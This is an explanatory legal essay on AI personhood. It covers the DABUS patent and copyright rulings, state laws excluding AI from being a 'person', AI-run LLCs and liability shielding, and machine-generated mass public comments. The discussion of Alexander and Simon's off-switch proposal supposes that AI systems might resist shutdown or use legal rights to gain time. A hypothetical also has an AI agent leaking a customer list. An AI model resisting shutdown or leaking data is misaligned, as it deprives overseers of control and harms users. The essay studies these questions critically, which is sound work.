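New Zealand's Parliament has done what Fletcher said Congress could do. The Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 settled long-standing grievances of the Māori tribes of the Whanganui River. It recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea and including its spiritual elements, as a legal person named Te Awa Tupua, with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person".

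A river can't file a claim or answer one, so the same section requires humans to do it for the river. Two people hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's human face. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other. They exercise the river's rights in its name, perform its duties and take responsibility for its liabilities. The Act also transferred the government's parts of the riverbed to the river and provided for a NZ$30 million fund to support its health.

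These arrangements answer the questions that Smith asked in *Naruto*. The river has duties as well as rights, it owns property, and its representatives hold an office that Parliament created, whereas PETA appointed itself to represent the monkey. Parliament did not need to enlarge the general definition of "person", so the Act made no other river a person. Like the British law of 1908 on company chemists, the Act put named human beings in charge of an entity that could not comply with the law by itself.

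A legislature could write a similar law for an AI agent, but it would need a reason. The Whanganui tribes regard the river as an ancestor, and giving the river legal status recognised that relationship in a way that ownership by the tribes or the government would not have. If the aim is only to get the towing contracts to a resident who wants them, she already has the right to request them herself, so giving her agent legal status and then appointing her to represent it would add nothing.

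### A patent application without a human inventor

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has tested the legal status of AI systems more than anyone else. In October 2018 he began applying for patents on a food or drink container and a light for attracting attention in an emergency. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. He said DABUS had received only general training and had come up with both ideas by itself.

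Thaler wanted the patents for himself, as the owner of DABUS, not for the machine. In the United States he filed a document in which DABUS supposedly assigned him its rights. The dispute was therefore about whether a human could obtain a right through a machine that the law does not recognise as a person.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor under the U.S. Patent Act. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the invention. Judge Stark relied on *Mohamad*, in which the Supreme Court had read "individual" to mean a human being, and found nothing in the Patent Act to suggest another meaning. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never "itself". It also requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventor, a statement Thaler had signed on behalf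 of his AI system, DABUS.

Thaler pointed to broader words elsewhere in the Patent Act. One section says that "whoever invents" something may obtain a patent, and the Dictionary Act's definition of "whoever" includes companies. Stark answered that this section is subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor. Another section uses "whoever" for those who infringe patents. Companies can infringe patents, but it doesn't follow that they can invent, and the Federal Circuit had already held that they can't.

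American patent law excludes both companies and AI systems as inventors for the same reason, so *Vidal* gives no guidance on a statute that includes companies, such as the Public Records Act. A city that wanted to refuse an AI agent's records request would need an argument that distinguishes AI agents from companies.

Stark did not examine whether DABUS had invented anything, because the patent office had not challenged Thaler's account. He also declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs. In April 2023, the US Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*.

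The UK Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention and requires an applicant to identify "the person or persons whom he believes to be the inventor". In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the inventor must be a natural person and that "DABUS is not a person at all" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2023). None of the judges who heard the case in the lower courts thought DABUS could be an inventor either.

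Thaler also argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, rejected this argument because the rule applies to physical things, and an idea for a container isn't one. The Supreme Court did not consider whether the law should allow patents on inventions that machines make autonomously.

### Why an Australian judge disagreed

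In July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia became the first judge to accept that an AI system could be an inventor. Days earlier South Africa had granted Thaler a patent naming the AI system DABUS as inventor, but its patent office does not examine applications on their merits, so it had not ruled on whether an AI system could be one.

Beach had more freedom to interpret "inventor" than the American and British judges. Australia's Patents Act 1990 does not define the word, and the rule that Thaler had supposedly broken only required him to provide the inventor's name. Beach observed that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever performs an action, like "dishwasher" and "computer", which can each describe a person or a machine. He gave little weight to dictionaries that define an inventor as a person, since they record how people used the word when only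 humans invented things.

Beach also considered the Act's stated object, which includes promoting technological innovation, and thought that refusing patents for machine-made inventions would work against it. Australian courts had long let the meaning of "invention" expand with technology, and he saw no reason to keep the meaning of "inventor" fixed. He accepted that only a "person" can be granted a patent, so DABUS could not own one. But the Act also lets a person obtain a patent by deriving title from the inventor, and he thought Thaler could do this as the owner and operator of DABUS, in the same way that people own the crops from their land or the young of their animals.

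In April 2022, five judges of the same court unanimously reversed the earlier judge's decision on the patent office's appeal. They began with the section listing who may receive a patent, which names first a person who is the inventor and then people who take their rights from the inventor, for example by assignment. In the judges' view, every route on the list starts with someone who can hold a right and pass it on. A machine can do neither, so Thaler could not derive a right from one. The judges also traced the law back to an English statute of 1624 and found that the right to a patent had always arisen from a human being's act of invention. They saw no sign that Parliament had meant to change this in 1990.

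Beach had asked whether the word "inventor" could describe DABUS, and in ordinary speech perhaps it can. The appeal judges asked whether the rest of the section would still work if it did, which is the better test of whether an old legal term should be read to cover something new. In *Quintavalle*, the House of Lords applied an old definition to cloned embryos, and the other rules on embryos still worked. Beach could keep the Australian section working only by borrowing a rule about crops and livestock, and the UK Supreme Court later refused to apply that kind of rule to inventions.

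Beach was worried about innovation. If nobody can patent what a machine invents, the machine's owner has a reason to keep the invention secret. The appeal judges did not dismiss this worry, but they warned against reading a statute according to the policy a judge would prefer, and thought that Parliament should decide who, if anyone, should profit from such inventions. Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in November 2022, which ended the case there.

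### Can a machine be an author?

Thaler's copyright case concerned a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. On his application, he listed himself as the picture's owner and a system he called the Creativity Machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it.

The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) Judge Millett inferred the meaning from the Act's other provisions:

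- A copyright belongs to the author at the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property.
- It normally lasts for the author's life and another 70 years.
- Some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- An unpublished work has protection whatever the author's "nationality or domicile".
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.
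- Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, and it assumes that they have owners who maintain and repair them.

Like Justice Souter in *Rowland*, Millett compared the alternative to forcing a square peg into a round hole. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and she also inferred that Congress accepted this requirement when it used the word "author" in the Act of 1976.

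Some items on the list are weak by themselves. Many human authors have no children and, as Millett herself noted, married women in the nineteenth century wrote books whose copyrights the law did not let them own. She treated no single trait as essential, and argued only that the provisions make most sense together if every author is human. She was less cautious about minds, writing that machines "do not intend anything", whereas the Federal Circuit had avoided ruling on whether machines can have beliefs.

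Thaler objected that this reading doesn't fit companies. An employer owns the copyright in what its employees create at work, even if the employer is a corporation with no human lifespan, spouse or domicile. Millett answered that the Act says the employer is "considered the author", which transfers an author's rights to someone who isn't one. A human employee still has to create the work. The Act sets a separate term for such works, usually 95 years from publication, because the term can't run from a corporation's death.

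Millett's method could be applied to the Public Records Act, though with less effect. A requester has to describe records, pay copying fees and perhaps go to court. Corporations do all of these through people, and none of them depends on having a family or a lifespan. A court could still exclude AI agents because they can't own money or sue, but it would have far fewer provisions to cite than Millett had.

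On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, had urged the Court to decline, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it. The Court could still consider the human-authorship requirement in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court declines to consider whether AI alone can create copyrighted* (2026) points out.

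### What the rulings leave to the user

Lord Kitchin remarked that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. The patent office's lawyer had said at the hearing that the office would have accepted a form naming Thaler as the inventor without asking whether that was true.

Two days after losing, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor for a related application. The accompanying papers still stated that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously and that Thaler was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". The official who heard the matter rejected the form because British law requires the name of the person whom the applicant believes to be the inventor, and Thaler had made it clear that he didn't believe he was. The High Court of England and Wales sets out this history in *Stephen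 Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). The court ruled that he could not now claim inventions he had credited to DABUS, as IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) reports.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed with the other courts that only a human can be an inventor, but in June 2024 it accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court thought that some human contribution can generally be found, even when an AI system did much of the work.

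American courts have not settled the legal position of the AI's user. The Federal Circuit said it was not deciding whether inventions that humans make with the help of AI can be patented. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author of his picture because he had made and used the Creativity Machine. But he had told the Copyright Office the opposite, and the D.C. Circuit held that he had raised the point too late. Whether a human can be the author in those circumstances remains undecided, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules*.

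Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the ruling to have little practical effect. It quotes Millett's remark that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", and infers that people will put their own names on the work. That may underestimate the obstacles, because the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the result to make the user its author. If someone types one sentence and accepts the first picture, the picture may have no copyright protection.

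The US Patent Office took a similar approach in guidance issued in November 2025, which the sponsor of California's SB 1159 cited in support of his bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) quotes a passage from the guidance that calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and likens them to laboratory equipment. The guidance keeps the ordinary test for inventorship, so a person who uses an AI system is an inventor only if they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

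Suppose the resident's printer keeps jamming. If she works out a new shape for the paper tray and her AI agent only draws it, she is the inventor. If she types "stop my printer jamming" and the agent produces a finished design, she may have contributed only the problem. The agent can't be the inventor because it isn't an individual, and she may not be the inventor either, because she didn't conceive the design. If neither of them is the inventor, nobody can validly patent the design.

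If she named herself as the inventor, the application would look like any other, and a patent office would rarely discover by itself that she had not invented the tray. But in the United States she would have to sign a declaration that she believes she is the inventor, and knowingly signing a false one is a crime. A competitor accused of copying the tray could also try to have the patent struck down by using her chat records to show that she was not the inventor.

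The resident asking for the towing contracts is in a stronger position than a user seeking a patent or copyright. Patents and copyrights go to the person who had the idea or made the work, so a user who leaves too much to the machine can lose them. The right to inspect public records doesn't depend on originality, so the resident can let the agent choose every word of her request and still be the person who made it, provided she wanted it made and it goes out in her name.

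## States write AI out of "person" and leave companies in, 2022 to 2026

The courts that ruled against Thaler and the animals applied statutes that did not mention AI. Since 2022, at least four states besides California have passed laws that mention it. Idaho and Utah forbid granting personhood to AI systems. North Dakota and Tennessee changed the definition of "person" used throughout their codes to exclude AI. Companies are still persons in all four states, so anyone who wants an AI system to exercise rights can try putting it in charge of a company.

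### Idaho and Utah bar personhood

Idaho's 2022 law was mainly about nature and farm animals. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop people from strengthening environmental protections by giving animals or objects some of a person's rights, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) follows the bill through its committee hearings and floor debates. Nichols told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared personhood for animals would interfere with its business. She conceded that nobody in Idaho was yet seeking personhood for anything non-human.

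Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", a word that covers human beings, and to "inanimate objects", which might cover corporations. Within a week she replaced it with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and included a savings clause, which preserved companies' personhood where the rest of the provision might seem to remove it. The House passed the new version by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5.

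Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) bars anyone from granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but doesn't define personhood. Its savings clause protects any municipality, corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. A court would almost certainly take this to mean the kinds of entity that existed before that date, although the literal wording leaves out companies formed later. The clause would not protect a new kind of entity, such as a form of company designed for AI systems to run.

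Utah followed in 2024. Representative Walt Brooks said he had laughed when a constituent suggested the bill, but he changed his mind after reading about campaigns for the personhood of rivers and animals, including Happy the elephant. Opponents included residents who hoped to protect the Great Salt Lake by making it a legal person. The House passed the bill 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6. As in Idaho, the votes split largely along party lines.

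Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is more precise than Idaho's section. It bars any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing. AI is first on the list, which also includes weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities are the courts, the legislature, local legislative bodies and any other public body that can make rules or decide disputes. "Legal personhood" means the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". The chapter has no savings clause for companies, but the phrase "a person other than an individual" presupposes that companies are persons.

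The definition casts doubt on Senator Michael Kennedy's suggestion in committee that the legislature could give the lake a right to function without making it a person. If personhood is a set of rights and obligations, giving the lake one right seems to give it some personhood. A court might instead read the definition to mean the whole set, in which case Utah could still give a lake, or an AI agent, a single right such as filing a form in its own name. The law also bars the legislature from granting personhood, but a later legislature can repeal the law by an ordinary vote, so in practice it mostly restrains courts, agencies and local governments.

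The Nonhuman Rights Project, the charity that had represented Happy, sued in January 2025. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), it challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional on its face. According to Liebman, the claims included a breach of the separation of powers. In May a trial court dismissed the case because it did not think a court should decide the dispute, so the constitutional arguments remain untested.

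### North Dakota and Tennessee change the definition

North Dakota ended up with a definition of "person", but an early text from its Legislative Assembly instead barred AI systems, animals, objects, corporations and government bodies from personhood and from "any right personhood entails". The next section exempted existing companies and municipalities, which left it unclear what the bar on corporations was meant to achieve.

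The sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, had read one article about rivers as legal persons and another about AI systems as inventors. In his testimony, recorded in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), he also mentioned another bill from that session, which defined "person" with a list ending in "other legal entity". He feared that this catch-all would spread to the rest of the code. In March 2023 a Senate committee voted 6 to 0 to replace his text with a new general definition. The House accepted the change 85 to 5, and the governor signed the bill in April, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1361* (2023).

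The final text of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* defines "person" as an individual, an organization, or a government or one of its parts. An exclusion clause then removes AI systems, environmental elements, animals, and inanimate objects from the definition. The clause uses "an animal" without "nonhuman", the mistake that Nichols had corrected in Idaho, but this does no harm here because the first sentence of the definition already includes individuals.

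Elsewhere in the code, "organization" includes a limited liability company and "any legal or commercial entity", as Counsel Stack reproduces it. Without the exclusion clause, somebody could have argued that an AI agent was such an entity. The definitions apply unless the context requires otherwise or a statute has its own definition.

North Dakota's definition and Utah's bar have different weaknesses. The definition controls only the word "person", so it doesn't directly affect a statute that gives a right to an "applicant" or a "requester". Utah's bar applies whatever word the statute uses, and it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a court can't set it aside merely because the context points the other way. But the bar depends on the vaguer idea of recognising personhood. If a resident's AI agent asked a Utah county for records and the clerk simply sent them, it would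 be hard to tell whether the county had recognised the agent's personhood.

Tennessee's law of 2026 leaves rivers and animals alone and deals only with machines. Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody introduced it in February 2025. In its original form, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849* had four definitions for the whole code:

- "Person" included a corporation, firm, company or association. It excluded AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine".
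- "Human being" meant a living member of the species Homo sapiens, including the unborn from fertilization onwards.
- "Life" meant the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, and excluded the same list of machines.
- "Natural person" meant a living member of the species, again excluding machines.

The bill then sat in committee for about a year. On 6 April 2026 the Senate adopted an amendment that, according to LegiList's *SB 837*, replaced all four definitions with a single statement that "person" does not include AI or the other items on the list. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 837*, the Senate passed the amended bill 26 to 6, and two days later the House passed it 93 to 2. The bill became Public Chapter 781 later that month, and the official caption in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* describes the enacted law in the same terms as the amendment.

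The amendment removed most of the bill's risks. The definition of "human being" would have brought the abortion dispute into every statute that uses the phrase, and a code-wide definition of "life" would have had to fit life insurance and life imprisonment. The narrower bill was also easier to support, and the House margin suggests that members of both parties voted for it.

### Does exclusion stop a company from blaming its software?

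Supporters of the newer bills often say that companies must not be able to shift blame to their software. This concern played little part in Idaho and Utah. In North Dakota it came from a member of the public, the engineer Richard Jensen, who warned lawmakers that an AI system could act without liability if there was "no person and bank account to sue". Even in Tennessee the sponsors mainly had other worries. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* lists robot chief executives, attempts to run chatbots for public office, and suicides among people attached to AI companions.

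Representative Cody Maynard, who filed an exclusion bill in Oklahoma, told SAN that if the law says AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI".

Maynard has a point. Suppose the resident's small business were in Tennessee and her AI agent again sent her customer list to a stranger. If the agent could be a person, the company that supplied it might argue that the agent alone was to blame, and the customer would have to sue a program with no money. Many states also let a jury divide fault among persons, so the supplier could ask the jury to assign some of the fault to the agent and reduce the supplier's share. Excluding AI from "person" blocks both arguments and keeps the program from becoming the resident's agent in the legal sense.

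Excluding AI from the definition of "person" does not by itself give a customer a claim against anyone. The customer still has to prove carelessness or a defect. Unlike California's AB 316, Tennessee's definition also doesn't stop a defendant from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

Companies also had little chance of shifting their liability to an AI system before states passed exclusion laws. According to Liebman, no court has recognised an AI system as a person, and the only government that may have done so is Saudi Arabia's, which announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, probably as a publicity stunt. The Canadian tribunal that ruled against Air Canada rejected the airline's argument about its chatbot without needing a statute on the subject. An exclusion law prevents companies from shifting their liability to a program, but it does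 not establish when they are liable.

### Bills that assign responsibility

A Missouri House bill, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, would exclude AI systems from "person" and declare them "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law. An AI system could not marry, own property or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. The bill would hold "the deployer or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system caused, and would void any attempt to put the blame solely on the system.

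Under that rule the customer would be better off than in Tennessee, because the sentence on responsibility doesn't mention carelessness. The customer could argue that somebody must pay even if everyone was careful. It is less clear who must pay, because the company that operates the agent is a "deployer", the resident who told it what to do seems to be a "user", and the bill has no rule for choosing between them. The bill also never defines the "user" to whom it gives the responsibility, though it does define an "end-user", who has no control over the system.

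Other parts of the bill favour companies. A developer or deployer that followed a risk-management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would escape criminal liability and punitive damages even if it was grossly negligent. Another passage protects developers from liability for a user's misuse and adds, "nor shall wrongdoing by the developer impute liability to the developer". Read literally, this excuses developers from liability for their own wrongdoing. The drafters presumably meant to write "deployer" or "user" in one of the two places.

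None of the liability rules depends on the declaration that AI systems are non-sentient. Owners are liable for their dogs' bites even though dogs are sentient. The declaration can't change whether an AI system has experiences, but it could stop a Missouri court from considering evidence that it does.

Ohio's House Bill 469 is very similar and in places uses the same words. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, supports the bill's aims but objects that its definition of AI would cover nearly everything in computing "from calculators on up" and that it leaves key duties such as "proper oversight and control" undefined. He also thinks that declaring that AI systems are not conscious and cannot marry suggests that they might be capable of both, since no legislature has felt the need to declare that hammers are not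 persons. Maynard had used the same comparison to argue for his Oklahoma bill, telling the Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

Legislatures have been slower to pass these broader bills than the short exclusions. The Missouri House's *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* records that a House committee approved the Nonsentience Act by 10 votes to 0 in 2026 and that nobody spoke against it. Another Missouri House bill, *HB 721*, repeats Utah's list almost word for word. *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (Eger, 2026) reported in June that most of Oklahoma's attempts to regulate AI had stalled in the 2026 session. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported on 9 November that Ohio lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline. Ohio bills that have not passed when the two-year session ends have to start again.

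### A company with software in charge

During the Idaho debate, Senator Michelle Stennett asked why the state should recognise corporations as persons but no other non-human entities. Nichols answered only that her bill would not affect corporations. Because of this exemption, a company can hold every right that an exclusion law denies to an AI system, and its owners can let an AI system make the company's decisions.

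Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, worked out an extreme version of this in 2014. He argued that American law might already allow an LLC with no human beings in it:

1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member, as lawyers call an LLC's owners.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
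3. The member puts money or other property into the company.
4. The member withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

The program in this scheme is never a legal person and doesn't need to be, because the company owns the property, signs the contracts and goes to court. The program's output determines what the company does.

An LLC is supposed to have members, and under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, it dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern argued that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes, whose drafters expected a company without members to fix that temporary problem or wind up. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the scheme could work but would be dangerous, because criminals would have the most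 to gain from a company that nobody controls.

Scherer's reading seems more likely to persuade a judge. The rules on members would make little sense if a company could go without members indefinitely, and courts have usually preferred readings that let the rest of the statute work. But the dispute matters less in practice because a human can stay on as the only member and approve whatever the program proposes, and no statute requires a company's owner to think independently. Two companies might also each be the other's only member, which would satisfy a rule that every LLC must have one.

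The exclusion laws don't prevent any of this. Company statutes usually require a director to be an individual and an LLC's manager to be a person, which may keep an AI system from formally holding those posts, but the human in the post can still follow the system's advice every time. North Dakota's exclusion clause covers the AI system, but a company the system runs remains an "organization". As Liebman notes, Linda Halsey argued in the *Idaho Law Review* in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI. Idaho could instead resolve the conflict by regulating those companies.

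If a limited liability company run by an AI agent asked a California city for its towing contracts, the clerk would have to answer. The Public Records Act includes limited liability companies in its definition of "person" and doesn't require that a human decide to make the request. An operator whose AI agent can't request records in its own name could pay to register a company and have the agent request them in the company's name.

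Duties would be harder to enforce. The company is a person, so a ban that begins "no person shall" would apply to it. But courts normally attribute to a company the intent of the people who work for it, and a prosecutor would find no such people here. A civil claim doesn't always require intent, but the company could pay only as much as it owned.

Missouri's bill would partly close this opening, because it would void the appointment of an AI system as a manager. Its property rule would do less, because it would assign assets that an AI system manages to the humans or "legally recognized organizations" responsible for operating it, and the LLC is such an organisation. The LLC would also count as the deployer, so it would be responsible for any harm and would pay from whatever money it had.

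Sometimes a victim can collect from the owners of a company that can't pay. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge who now advises clients on AI, told SAN that one legal person can own another. Whether the parent is liable for its subsidiary depends partly on whether the two kept up the corporate formalities that separate them. Bayern's company, if it existed, would have no parent or member to sue. The victim would have to sue the person who set it up or the developer of its software, and prove that one of them was at fault.

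### Many small companies and one shared model

Claudio Zucca has analysed how owners could exploit a law that made AI systems persons with limited liability, which would stop victims from reaching the owners' money. Solum (2026) published Zucca's abstract in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca's reasoning also applies to AI-run LLCs, which already have limited liability.

The first problem is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a business uses 1,000 AI agents to manage deliveries, and one accident could cause $10 million of harm. If a single company with $5 million runs all the agents, a victim can recover half the loss. If the business gives each agent its own company with $5,000, a victim can recover only $5,000, although the business holds the same total. A legislature could require each company to hold more capital, but the business can choose how many companies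 to create and how much activity to put in each. According to Zucca, a business that puts a few agents in each company still keeps most of its protection from liability.

A shared model makes this worse. Insurance works because most policyholders don't have their accidents on the same day. If all 1,000 agents run on one developer's model, a single defect can make them all fail at once. The developer can do the most to prevent that, but under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm.

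Zucca compares the developer to a lender that sells its loans to investors, who lose money if the borrowers don't pay. Rules for these sales require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk, so it has some reason to lend carefully. In Zucca's model, a developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that the companies running its agents can't pay. If nobody can observe how much work the developer does on safety, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause.

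Ordinary capital rules might not help either. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, which requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in about two hundred. Preventing a rarer failure doesn't reduce the capital a company has to hold, so the company gets almost no reward under the rule for preventing it, even if the failure would have been enormous.

Zucca would count the liability of all entities under common control together, and would make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for the harm. A state could adopt both measures for AI-run companies without changing its definition of "person". Ohio's bill, as Ehrett describes it, would instead protect the parent of a company that uses AI unless somebody could show intentional wrongdoing, which would make it easier to leave the losses in a subsidiary with little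 money.

### Should legislatures leave the question open?

Ehrett opposes personhood for AI systems mainly because he doesn't see how a court could hold one to account. A chatbot is an interface to a model that may run in many data centres at once, so it isn't obvious whether the law should hold the interface or the model responsible, or what punishing either would mean. He also expects personhood to strengthen the companies that make AI. A model can't exist outside the hardware it runs on, so its developer would become its guardian and could campaign for the model's "rights" while pursuing the company's own interests. PETA's conduct in the case of Naruto the monkey gives some support to this worry.

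He also argues, less convincingly, that basing legal personhood on intelligence would make people with intellectual disabilities seem less than full persons. But a legislature could make some AI systems persons without applying an intelligence test to anyone else. Human beings could remain persons because they are human, just as companies are persons because they have registered.

Some opponents are more concerned about safety than accountability. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name four prominent ones: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the physicist Max Tegmark. They worry that rights for AI would make it harder to justify a compulsory off-switch for dangerous systems. If an AI system had a right to go on existing, someone could ask a court to keep it running, and a delay of even a few hours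 might be disastrous.

Alexander and Simon, of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, answer by distinguishing an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system but stores its state and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that someone can restart it, while a kill-switch permanently deletes it. American law already balances one person's rights against the safety of others and requires fair procedures when the government takes a right away. Alexander and Simon conclude that these principles would permit suspension in almost every situation that matters for safety but might make deletion harder to justify.

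They add that a capable system might resist less if it expected fair treatment than if its operators could delete it at will. This prediction is the weakest part of their case because it concerns systems that don't yet exist. A dangerous system could also use its legal protections to gain time. Their point about suspension is stronger, because courts already allow officials to act first and hold a hearing afterwards in some emergencies. It assumes that suspending the system would work, but a government that gave AI no rights would have to assume the same.

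In the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, Forrest drew on legal history to observe that American law has never had a single definition of "person". She asked what a court should do if an AI system convinced it that the system could think and was unhappy with its treatment. In a passage that Ehrett quotes, she wonders whether the legal answer would then be, "Too bad, you are effectively chattel". Ehrett would respond that the system was only predicting words. The two disagree about what could count as evidence, since a model trained on human writing can produce a moving complaint whether or not it has a real grievance.

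*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, accuses the legislatures of inconsistency because the states with laws against AI personhood have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Some people defend embryo personhood because an embryo has the potential to become a person, and the essay applies the same reasoning to AI systems that may come to resemble humans. The comparison is easy to draw from Tennessee's original bill, which included the unborn in "human being" and excluded machines from "person". But the bill's drafters relied on species membership and didn't mention potential, and the charge of inconsistency works only against people who argue from potential.

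The two sides are closer on current law than their conclusions suggest. Alexander and Simon don't think today's AI systems meet the usual criteria for natural personhood, and they don't recommend building systems that would. A definition like Tennessee's therefore denies AI nothing they would grant it now, and the legislature can amend it later. They would have more reason to object to Missouri's declaration, which settles a question of fact about every future system in advance. Utah's bar also keeps judges from considering the question. Liebman thinks courts should be free to decide it, partly because the sponsors relied on dubious stories, such as one about a Texas brothel that was about to give its robots workers' rights.

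A legislature that excludes AI systems from personhood too soon can repeal the exclusion when better evidence arrives, though any system that deserved protection would have gone without it in the meantime. Personhood granted too soon would be harder to undo, because by then the new persons might own property and owe debts, and the companies behind them would have money to defend their status.

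## Machine-written comments and California's SB 1159, 2017 to 2026

California's SB 1159 deals with a problem that already exists, while the laws in Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee mostly anticipate machines that might one day claim rights. Public bodies have to accept comments and records requests from almost anyone, and software lets a few people send enough of them to swamp an office or make an opinion look more popular than it is. In the best-known cases, people and companies used software to send comments, often under other people's names or invented ones, and no machine claimed a right of its own.

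### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million public comments. The New York Attorney General investigated them and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

Both sides had submitted fake comments. A campaign funded by large broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. It relied on marketing firms to get people's consent, for instance by offering prizes, but firms invented the consent and used names and addresses they already had. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. A 19-year-old college student used software that made up senders to submit more than 7.7 million comments supporting the rules.

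Simple programs that filled in templates were enough to produce the 2017 flood of comments, although California's Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection attributes it to "AI bots". The committee quotes the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, on a batch of more than a million comments that regulators noticed only because hundreds of thousands were "uncannily similar". A current language model could word every comment differently, and investigators would lose that clue.

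The broadband companies, the marketing firms and the student were all persons, and each could lawfully have commented in their own name, so a narrower definition of "person" would not have prevented any of this.

In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations on mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments. It treated these as separate problems, although one message can be all three. If a campaign gets thousands of real people to send the same letter, an agency can use software to group the copies and read the text once. If somebody finds their name on a comment they never sent, the agency can remove the comment from its website or take the name off. Computer-generated comments are harder to deal with, because a good argument about a regulation is useful whoever or whatever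 produced it. Federal agencies have to consider the relevant points people raise but don't have to count the letters for and against.

If an agency followed this strictly, a flood of comments would do it little harm beyond taking up time to read. Local boards are more vulnerable because their members often care how many people object.

### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage a shift to electric ones. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules and rejected them 7 to 5, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

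In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the messages came from CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The investigation, which Government Technology reprinted, names Matt Klink, a Southern California public affairs consultant who has taken credit for the campaign. A sponsored article in a trade publication said the campaign had left the district's staff "reeling".

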